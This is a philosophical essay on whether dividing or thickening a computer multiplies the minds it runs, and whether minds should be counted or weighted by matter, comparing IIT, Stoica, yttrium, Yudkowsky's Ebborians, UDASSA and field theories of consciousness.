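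Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects that whether a system has the most Φ depends on other systems, so two physically identical systems could differ in consciousness because only one is part of a system with more Φ. Blackmon argues that the theory must give up exclusion to treat consciousness as intrinsic, meaning dependent only on the conscious thing itself. Sider accepts that consciousness isn't intrinsic, but Tononi and Koch present its intrinsic nature as an attraction of their theory. The one-mind view of slicing has the same drawback, since the front half of an uncut wire can be just like a separate slice without belonging to a separate mind.

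A computationalist can't get the exclusion rule by accepting the whole theory it comes from, because that theory denies that running a program is enough for a mind. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compare pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic computer that stores its instructions in memory, as ordinary computers do, and simulates the other system exactly. On their analysis, the two are equivalent in function but not in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. A digital computer could therefore reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience. Tononi and Koch expect such a computer to "experience next to nothing".

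If they are right, dividing an ordinary computer into parts doesn't multiply a rich mind, because the computer doesn't have one. Division might still multiply minds in other hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain.

Counterfactual independence suggests a rule that is more congenial to computationalists. On this rule, the number of minds is the largest number of systems that could all run the program on different inputs at once. Two systems that share a gate can't do this, and neither can A** and A. If the inputs of A and A* are tied, we can ask instead whether signals inside one could change without changing the other. Leaving aside doubtful atoms, the rules give these numbers:

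| What counts as a mind | Uncut computer with two strands and three gates | A and A* |
|---|---|---|
| Every system that runs the program | 27 | 3 |
| Only systems with no smaller part that runs it | 8 | 2 |
| Only systems that are not part of a larger one that runs it | 1 | 1 |
| Only the overlapping system with the most Φ | 1, if the whole has the most | 2 |
| As many systems as could run on different inputs at once | 1 | 2 |

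The last rule gives the numbers that most people expect, without any claim about Φ. But it was chosen partly because it gives those numbers, and it is still hard to explain how an idle barrier can add an experience.

### Are too many minds a problem?

Roelofs would question the need for such rules. In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds*, Roelofs (2024) examines metaphysical, phenomenological and moral reasons for thinking that overlapping minds are worse than overlapping objects, and concludes that they all fail. Roelofs argues that a theory isn't refuted by implying that each of us contains trillions of minds, but doesn't claim that we do.

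The moral reasons are the most pressing, because of cases like the large and small patients. As Segal reports, Roelofs replies that the principle about relieving the most subjects is true only if we count by "almost identity", treating candidates that share nearly everything as one. Ordinary morality never had to choose between this and strict counting, because we assumed both gave the same number. Segal answers that once we ask the question, it is overwhelmingly plausible that every distinct subject should count.

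Someone could also say that the overlapping subjects share a single pain, and that the number of pains matters, not the number of subjects who have them. Cutter finds this implausible, because it would surely be worse if a second person felt the same pain. Cutter also doubts that the subjects would share only one pain. If a pain is a complicated event in the brain, the same event minus the movement of one particle also seems to be a pain.

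Roelofs's reply is convincing for a person with or without one atom, because it is hard to see how counting such closely overlapping subjects separately would be better for them. The reply is harder to apply to an uncut computer. If we start with the front strand at all 100 billion gates and switch to the back strand one gate at a time, each system is almost identical to the one before, sharing all but one of its gates, but the last system shares nothing with the first. Near-identity therefore doesn't sort the systems into groups we could count. It works much better after slicing, when the mixed systems are no longer connected and only two groups remain, one on each side of the sheet.

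### Rereading the same machine

All these rules are ways to choose between different pieces of matter. Stoica (2023) argues in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* that even one piece of matter carries out many computations at once, because nothing in the machine determines what its states stand for.

Stoica describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer. The pointer moves from x to y only when the knob is at b and the switch is at c. If b, c and y all stand for 1, the device is an AND gate. If they all stand for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same device is an OR gate. Each of the three parts has two possible labellings, so the device has eight readings.

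Stoica then proves a similar result for whole programs. Suppose a program keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never returns to an earlier reading. Runs on different inputs can then never pass through the same state, so they are like parallel tracks, with one state on each track at every tick of the clock. Swapping the names of the states on two tracks turns a run on one input into a run on the other, and every step still follows the program. A program with n bits of input has 2ⁿ tracks, and at least (2ⁿ − 2)! ways of renaming the states swap any given two. With three bits, that is 6! = 720.

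Stoica demonstrates this with two friends who want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. A program checks only the division in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. A formula then converts this into the difference for any other division. If the other friend receives the 25-cent coin and a 5-cent coin, the difference becomes 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, so that division is fair. Stoica holds that the program performed these other calculations too, in encrypted form. But the conversion uses the values of the coins and does the arithmetic for the new division, so the formula seems to perform the other calculations.

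Stoica concludes that if a computer has a mind, it has "many distinct minds unaware of one another". Stoica thinks that human minds are not ambiguous in this way, and so infers that they are not computations. Physical limits on division don't bound the number of these minds, because interpreting the same computer in a new way requires no additional matter.

The eight readings of the gate pose little threat to functionalism, because they rename the states without changing the pattern of causes, which is all functionalists care about. By Pruss's definition of matching systems, all eight describe the same system.

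Renaming the states of a whole computer is a more serious problem, because it can turn a run on one input into a run on another. Chalmers can block many such readings by requiring each part of the computation to correspond to its own region of the machine. A reading that scrambles the whole memory together would usually fail this test. Stoica objects that the requirement would rule out universal computers, since one machine can simulate another whose parts are arranged differently. This overstates the difficulty, because several cells in one machine can stand for a single cell in another and still form a region of their own. But real software also moves data between memory and disk while it runs, so the regions can't be fixed in advance. A computationalist therefore needs a definition that lets data move without letting every run count as every other. Stoica's theorem is good evidence that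 a sequence of states alone is not enough to identify a mind, but this is a reason to require more structure rather than to conclude that one run contains many minds.

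## Should minds be measured instead of counted?

Every rule for counting minds gives an odd or unclear answer for some machine. Another response is to stop counting and give each mind a weight, or measure, in proportion to the matter that runs it. Slicing then divides a fixed total. If an uncut computer has a weight of 1, ten rounds of cutting leave 1,024 slices that weigh 1/1,024 each, and together they still weigh 1. In a world of endlessly divisible matter, someone could keep setting one half aside and cutting the other, and the infinitely many slices would weigh

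1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

There might still be infinitely many minds, but their number isn't a problem if, for example, the badness of a pain depends on its total weight. It then makes no difference whether atoms stop the cutting after 21 rounds. These weights differ from Bostrom's fractional minds, because on his account two reliable, fully separate halves each have one whole mind.

### A red light and a green light

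In *Weighting the probability of being a mind*, yttrium uses a puzzle about probability to argue for weights. One computer simulates a mind that sees a red light, and another simulates a mind that sees a green light. If you know only that you are one of these minds, the chance that you will see red seems to be 1/2. If a third computer ran the red-seeing mind in exactly the same states as the first, counting computers would give 2/3.

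Suppose that someone slices the red computer before switching it on, so that no existing mind has to split, and then moves the halves apart. Counting gives 1/2 when the distance is zero and 2/3 when it is very large, but yttrium can see no natural way to fill in the values between. So yttrium proposes weighting each mind by the mass, or perhaps the number of electrons, of the matter that computes it:

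P(red) = m(red) / (m(red) + m(green))

The two halves have the same total mass as the original, so the probability stays at 1/2 at every distance. Further cuts widen the gap between the two methods:

| Rounds of cutting | Red-seeing slices | Chance of red by counting | Chance of red by matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 1/2 |
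| endless | infinitely many | approaches 100% | 1/2 |

The puzzle about distance is weaker if Bostrom is right that the second mind begins when the insulation goes in, because the chance of red then reaches 2/3 while the halves are still side by side. A leaky insulator could supply the missing values between 1/2 and 2/3. If the red computer has a quantity of experience q between 1 and 2, the chance of red is q/(q + 1), which is 64% for Bostrom's example of 1.78.

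Weighting by matter also has a problem unrelated to cutting. If the red computer weighs 2 kg and the green one 1 kg, this weighting gives red a probability of 2/3 from the start, even though the two programs run equally well. After some criticism, yttrium dropped the specific claim about mass and said only that the probability is an extensive quantity, meaning that it adds up across a system's parts, as mass and volume do but temperature does not.

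### The Ebborians

The cut that yttrium describes is modelled on the Ebborians, the aliens in *Where Physics Meets Experience*, a 2008 story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An Ebborian's brain is a flat sheet carrying electrical charges. It grows thicker, then splits into two thinner working sheets, and the Ebborian stays conscious throughout. One character asks when one mind becomes two, since the charges in the two sheets still affect each other for many picoseconds, and another replies that no experiment could determine this.

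A third character, Yu'el, shows a problem with counting copies to predict what you will experience. Suppose someone anaesthetises you and splits your brain into 500,000 thin sheets, which wake up in green rooms, and three much thicker ones, which wake up in red rooms. If you count copies, you should expect green with a probability of 99.9994%. But the green sheets could then fuse into one brain and the red sheets into another, leaving one mind of each kind. By the same counting, an Ebborian who arranged to split into many copies after winning a lottery, and to fuse again later, could expect to win almost any lottery.

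Weighting the sheets by thickness stops the split from changing each colour's weight. If the 500,000 thin sheets are together as thick as the three thick ones, each colour has a weight of 1/2 before, during and after the split.

In the sequel, *Where Experience Confuses Physicists*, the whole planet keeps splitting along a fourth dimension, often unevenly. The probability that the Ebborians find themselves on a given side is proportional to the square of its thickness. When one side is twice as thick as the other, they find themselves on the thicker side four times out of five, instead of the two out of three expected from weighting by thickness. When the ratio is 3 to 1, it is nine times out of ten instead of three out of four.

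This is Yudkowsky's link to quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement splits the world into branches, one for each result. Each branch has a number called an amplitude, and under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. Yudkowsky explained in a comment that the story only gives the Ebborians an analogous puzzle and doesn't place quantum physics in a fourth dimension.

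When LessWrong republished *Where Physics Meets Experience*, a reader objected that the Ebborians would really see a linear dependence on thickness. That seems right for ordinary slicing. If a computer's weight were the square of its share of the matter, cutting it in half would leave a total weight of (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and each further round of cutting would halve the total again. Quantum amplitudes avoid this because an even split gives each branch an amplitude of 1/√2, so the squares still add up to 1.

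Quantum theory is nevertheless a precedent for weighting. Suppose someone repeats an experiment 100 times, and each run has a 90% chance of one result and a 10% chance of another. If each run makes two branches and every branch counts equally, nearly all observers should see a split close to 50–50, but we see about 90 to 10. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *When Worlds Collide* that a standard statistical test would therefore reject the idea that our world is typical. He adds that saying we should care more about worlds like ours doesn't help, because it would still be surprising to find ourselves in one. So a weight that only expresses how much we care can't serve as a probability.

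Ha'ro, one of the Ebborians, suggests that counting could still explain the squares. Perhaps sides of the world that become too thin crack and fall apart, or merge with thicker ones. If the minimum thickness has the right value, about four times as many surviving worlds will come from the thicker side of a 2 to 1 split as from the thinner side. This physical limit on division would then make the weights unnecessary. The story leaves open whether this is correct, and the explanation would apply to sliced computers only if a similar law held for them.

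### Almond's hidden minds

Paul Almond defended a more ambitious version of weighting in his seven-essay series *Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value* (the website Reducing Suffering keeps archived links). He holds that if several machines are running you, a machine with more redundancy is more likely to be the one causing your experiences. A wire twice as thick as it needs to be is a simple example of redundancy.

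In an online discussion of the essays, Almond imagined a billion computers each simulating you about to find a red ball in a box, and one computer simulating you about to find a blue ball. Almond thinks you should expect red. On the type view the chances are even, because the billion identical runs count once. Almond replies that physical runs are never quite identical. A switch may represent a 1 with 11.964 volts in one computer and 11.985 volts in another, and one could treat each machine and the room around it as a larger program. A type theorist can answer that only the 1s and 0s matter, but Almond regards this as a preference for one way of interpreting the machine.

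Almond also uses measure for minds that are hard to detect. Suppose that a simulated mind encrypts itself step by step, so that an observer needs an ever longer program to find it. No single step seems to end its existence. Almond proposes that the mind's measure falls, because a smaller share of the algorithms that could find something like this mind will find it. The mind would notice no change. But someone who might be in either of two situations, one with a thousandth of the measure of the other, should think it much less likely that they are in the one with less measure. Almond says this is almost like having fewer minds, except that there are no absolute numbers, only something like a density.

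The other person in the discussion asked, "More ways for who to find you?" There are infinitely many possible algorithms, so it is unclear what a share of them means until someone gives each one a weight.

### One extra bit

A proposal by the computer scientist Wei Dai answers that question by making shorter programs count for more. Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, explains how it works. Suppose that the shortest program that generates a universe is n bits long, and that a second program of m bits finds a particular experience in that universe and prints a description of it. The universe then contributes

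1/2^(n+m)

to the weight of the experience. Each extra bit halves the weight, because a random string of bits is half as likely to begin with a given program that is one bit longer. This approach later acquired the name UDASSA. The first half of the name stands for the universal distribution, which *Summary of UDASSA* defines as the probability that an abstract computer will print a given string when it runs a random program. The second half stands for the absolute self-selection assumption, roughly that you should reason as if your present experience had been drawn at random according to these weights.

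Someone commenting on yttrium's post applied the idea to slicing. Compare a 2 kg computer with the two 1 kg computers that slicing it produces. To pick out one of the halves, you have to say which one, and that takes one more bit. If describing the whole takes L bits, each half takes L + 1, so the halves together weigh

2 × 1/2^(L+1) = 1/2^L,

the same as the whole. After r rounds there are 2^r slices, each of which takes r extra bits to pick out, and the total is still 1/2^L. Weighting by matter would then follow from a general rule about descriptions instead of being an assumption about mass.

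Paul Christiano, whose 2011 post on the subject is listed on LessWrong's page *UDASSA*, argues for measuring minds. He considers a computer two atoms thick that divides into two computers, each one atom thick. If the thick computer counts for less than the two thin ones together, then dividing it has moral value, and anyone who holds this view has to say exactly when the change occurs. If it counts for as much as both, then some machines count for more than others that run the same program. Christiano finds the second option easier to accept.

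The same rule deals with the overlapping and reinterpreted minds that made counting hard. Finney estimates that about 300 bits are enough to locate a brain-sized region in the visible universe, and that the whole program for finding an experience could be under 1,000 bits. To find the same experience in the vibrations of a crystal, the program would have to contain the entire pattern, probably gigabytes, so the crystal adds practically nothing to the experience's weight. Likewise, in a machine with two strands at each of 100 billion gates, specifying a typical mixture of front and back strands takes 100 billion bits. There are 2^(100 billion) mixtures, but each has only about 1/2^(100 billion) of the machine's weight, so together they weigh about as much as the machine.

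The extra bit is less certain than it seems from this arithmetic. Another commenter pointed out that extra copies may not matter if the task is to find the simplest directions to some computer running the program, and that a larger computer takes more bits, not fewer, if the directions must list every particle. The person who proposed the extra bit agreed that the difference is probably not exactly one bit in general.

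In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, also from 2005, Finney notes that different abstract computers give different weights, which agree only up to a constant factor, and that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one computer. The claim that slicing changes nothing depends on a factor of exactly two, which is well within that uncertainty. The infinite case is safer because the weights are probabilities, so they can't add up to more than 1, whichever abstract computer defines them.

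Finney was more worried about quantum branches. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the universe has so many branches that locating one brain among them might take more bits than writing out its experience. The ordinary world would then contribute almost nothing to the weight of our experiences. Finney called this a serious problem and had no solution.

### Which matter counts, and for how long?

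Readers of yttrium's post asked what happens if someone puts a 1 kg rock on top of a 1 kg computer. Yttrium replied that the rock adds nothing because it isn't doing the computation. The same reasoning applies to a billion television screens showing a recording of the computer's states, since no picture on a screen causes the next one. A harder case is a 100 kg computer in which 1 kg runs a conscious program and 99 kg runs Solitaire. Presumably only the 1 kg should count, but a real computer is harder to divide because the two programs share a power supply, a clock and often a processor.

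Whether matter takes part in carrying the signal may be a better test of its relevance than whether the program needs it. The second test fails for a thick wire, where either half would be enough on its own, so the program doesn't need the front half or the back half.

Even then, several quantities pass yttrium's test. Mass, volume, electric charge and the number of electrons all add up across slices, so their totals stay the same when someone cuts a computer in two. But they give different results for computers made of different materials. An aluminium wire with the same length and resistance as a copper one has about half the mass but more than three times as many free electrons, which carry current. Replacing copper with aluminium would therefore make a mind count about half as much if measured by mass, and more than three times as much if measured by free electrons. Slicing gives no reason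 to prefer either measure. Christiano, who accepts that some machines count for more, thinks that comparing different materials seems to require arbitrary choices.

Time raises the same problem as matter. One reader suggested that if more matter gives a mind more weight, so should a longer run, which would give slow minds more weight than fast ones. If two computers have the same mass, and one takes an hour to run an experience while the other takes ten, the slower mind would have ten times the weight. The reader added that relativity causes no trouble if we use the computer's rest mass and the time that passes for the mind itself. Counting time would at least help with shared hardware. A 100 kg machine that spends 1% of its time on a mind would give it the same weight as a 1 kg machine that runs only that mind over the same period.

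Finney reached a similar result from the length of descriptions, because a large, slow mind can be located in the universe with a shorter description than a small, fast one. Finney tentatively accepted this and its implication that uploading yourself to a tiny, fast computer might reduce your measure so much that it would be like taking a large chance of dying. If weight is proportional to matter and time, a machine with a thousandth of the relevant matter that runs a thousand times faster gives each experience a millionth of its former weight. Finney also predicted that we are unlikely to be miniaturised or sped-up minds unless there are enough of them to compensate.

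In the 1998 discussion, shaving off half of every double-thick component seemed to harm nobody. But if weight is proportional to matter, the shaving would be about as bad as a 50% chance of death, even though the person inside could not detect it and would live exactly the same life.

### Would a thicker computer bet differently?

*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, another online post, tries to settle the matter with bets. Two flat, mirror-image computers can be stuck together face to face to make one thick computer, then peeled apart again. If each half keeps the experience it had alone, the thick computer should have twice as much experience as either flat one.

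The test is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how someone should bet on a coin toss that decides how many times they will face the same question. Here the coin decides whether there will be one thin computer or two, all running the same person. Each computer can pay c for a ticket that is worth 1 if there are two. The average gain for each toss is

½ × (−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c,

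which is positive as long as the ticket costs less than 2/3. So each computer should bet as if the probability of two computers were 2/3. Now replace the two thin computers with one that is twice as thick. It buys only one ticket, and the average gain is

½ × (−c) + ½ × (1 − c) = ½ − c.

The computer should therefore bet as if the probability of being thick were 1/2. Weighting by matter would make it 2/3, or 1,000/1,001 if the thick machine were a thousand times as thick as the thin one. The post adds that two people in a box would order two meals if asked, but a double-thick computer would order one, because it runs exactly the same program as a thin one. It concludes that merging the computers destroys experience.

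The same test counts against weighting in the case of the two lights. Suppose the red computer is twice as thick as the green one, and each mind can spend 60 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if that mind sees red. Weighting by thickness gives red a probability of 2/3, so both minds buy. Together, they spend $1.20 and get back $1.

But a believer in weights can say that the heavier mind's gain of 40 cents matters twice as much, so it counts as 80 cents against the other's loss of 60. The same dispute came up in the comments on yttrium's post. Suppose a coin toss decided whether a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible runs on a 1 kg or a 2 kg computer, and the machine doesn't know the result. Option A makes five paperclips if the computer weighs 1 kg, and option B makes four if it weighs 2 kg. A is better on average, by 2.5 paperclips to 2. In reply, yttrium said that the machine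 should choose B if it wants to experience paperclips, since the four would then count double. The other side answered that this only writes the weights into the machine's goals. A machine that cared about the square of its mass would pursue its goal just as consistently.

That answer is fair, but it also undermines the bets as evidence against weighting. If an engineer tied the outputs of the two thin computers together so that they placed a single bet, the right odds would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, even though on the token view there would still be two minds. The odds depend on the number of bets, which need not match the amount of experience. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* partly concedes this by noting that betting is not always a reliable guide to probability.

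### Half the water, and trillions of shrimp

Ethical cases have the same difficulty, because people's judgements about them already depend on what they think matters. *On building Omelas for shrimp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a water computer that runs a person. If slicing the computer in half made a second person, then pouring the water out of one half would kill somebody. Yet pouring out half the water without slicing first would kill nobody, although the same amount of water would remain. The post rejects this as implausible and concludes that identical copies add nothing. For copies that differ slightly, it treats uniqueness as a matter of degree, so that killing a simulated person is wrong in proportion to how much that person differs from the most similar one still running.

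Michael St. Jules, replying on the forum, set out two alternatives. One is to count physically separate runs, so that slicing adds moral weight and pouring out half of an uncut machine takes none away. The other is to weigh experience by some quantity that slicing preserves, such as volume. If the uncut machine produces one unit of experience an hour, the three views give these amounts:

| What someone does | Copies add nothing | Count separate runs | Weigh by volume |
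|---|---|---|---|
| Slices the computer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pours out half without slicing | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Slices, then pours out one half | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

St. Jules points out that counting minds doesn't produce the sudden moral difference behind the post's objection. If someone pours out one half immediately after slicing, that half has had no time to experience anything, so the result is the same as pouring without slicing. If the half runs for an hour first, it has an hour of experience, and the difference grows gradually. This answers the objection for anyone who cares only about experiences, but not for someone who thinks killing is bad in itself. St. Jules notes that such a person faces sudden moral differences anyway, for example when someone creates a completely new mind and kills it at once.

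One measure St. Jules suggests is the number of runs at the level of particles. This makes weighting a form of the already-many view, since the total would depend on the number of atoms and not on where anyone had put insulation. St. Jules was once sympathetic to weighting but now suspects that it is an attempt to make something inherently vague precise, and thinks counting is about as easy to defend as weighting.

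The post's guess of 10,000 distinct kinds of shrimp mind at birth and a million possible environments allows 10 billion distinct shrimp lives. Farms kill about 500 billion shrimp a year, or 50 for each distinct life. On the post's own view, improving conditions in a tenth of the farms would then achieve almost nothing, because the same bad lives would continue in the others. It might even be better to make all farms identical, because torturing trillions of shrimp in surroundings that matched atom for atom would do no more harm than torturing one.

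The post calls its numbers complete guesses and admits that torturing two identical people seems worse than torturing one. St. Jules objects that an impartial person who accepted the view would have no reason to mind being tortured if an exact copy elsewhere was going to suffer in the same way. (Bostrom uses a similar case against the type view.) St. Jules also doubts that shrimp lives ever match exactly, since a shrimp's visual field probably changes at least 30 times a second. If just one detail could be light or dark at each change, a second and a half would allow more than 35 trillion sequences. But if uniqueness comes in degrees, lives that differ in a few such details are still close to duplicates, so similarity matters more than the number of exact matches.

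### Fields instead of programs

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look to physics for a total amount of consciousness that is conserved. Some theories identify consciousness with the energy and shape of a region in a physical field, such as the electric field that active neurons produce. Cutting such a region in two leaves each part with less energy than the whole had. There might then be two centres of awareness, but the total amount of consciousness would stay the same, or at least not increase.

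The capacitor from the first section shows how this could work. The electric field between its plates stores ½CV² of energy, which is 3.1 microjoules at 2.5 volts. Slicing halves the capacitance C and leaves the voltage V unchanged, so each half stores about 1.6 microjoules. But energy can't be the only thing that matters. The capacitor in a camera flash stores several joules, over a million times as much, and presumably feels nothing. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy therefore have in mind complex patterns that persist in a field. They want such a theory to explain how conscious a given pattern is, why awareness is unified and has limits, and, ideally, how it was useful in evolution. No existing theory does all of this in detail.

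They suggest that such a pattern might have no spare dimension to cut along, unlike the water pipes, which can be cut along their depth. Slicing would then destroy the mind instead of copying it. If a cut were possible, they expect the halves to be inferior in some way, perhaps slower, more error-prone, less detailed or less intense in feeling. The halves of the sliced electrical circuit keep its voltages and timing, so they are not slower, more error-prone or less detailed. If the halves felt less intensely, they would be wrong about their own experience, like Joe in Chalmers's thought experiment. A field theorist could avoid this problem by saying, as Bostrom does, that only the quantity of experience falls.

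Field theorists have a reason to expect more experience where there is more of the field, because they hold that the field is the experience. Computationalists can't use this reason, since they hold that a machine's material matters only because it runs the program. If they weight minds by matter, they have to explain why a thicker wire should add anything when it doesn't change the computation. The extra bit is their best attempt so far, but it gives a thick computer more weight only because the computer is easier to find, and it is hard to see why that should make a pain inside it matter more.
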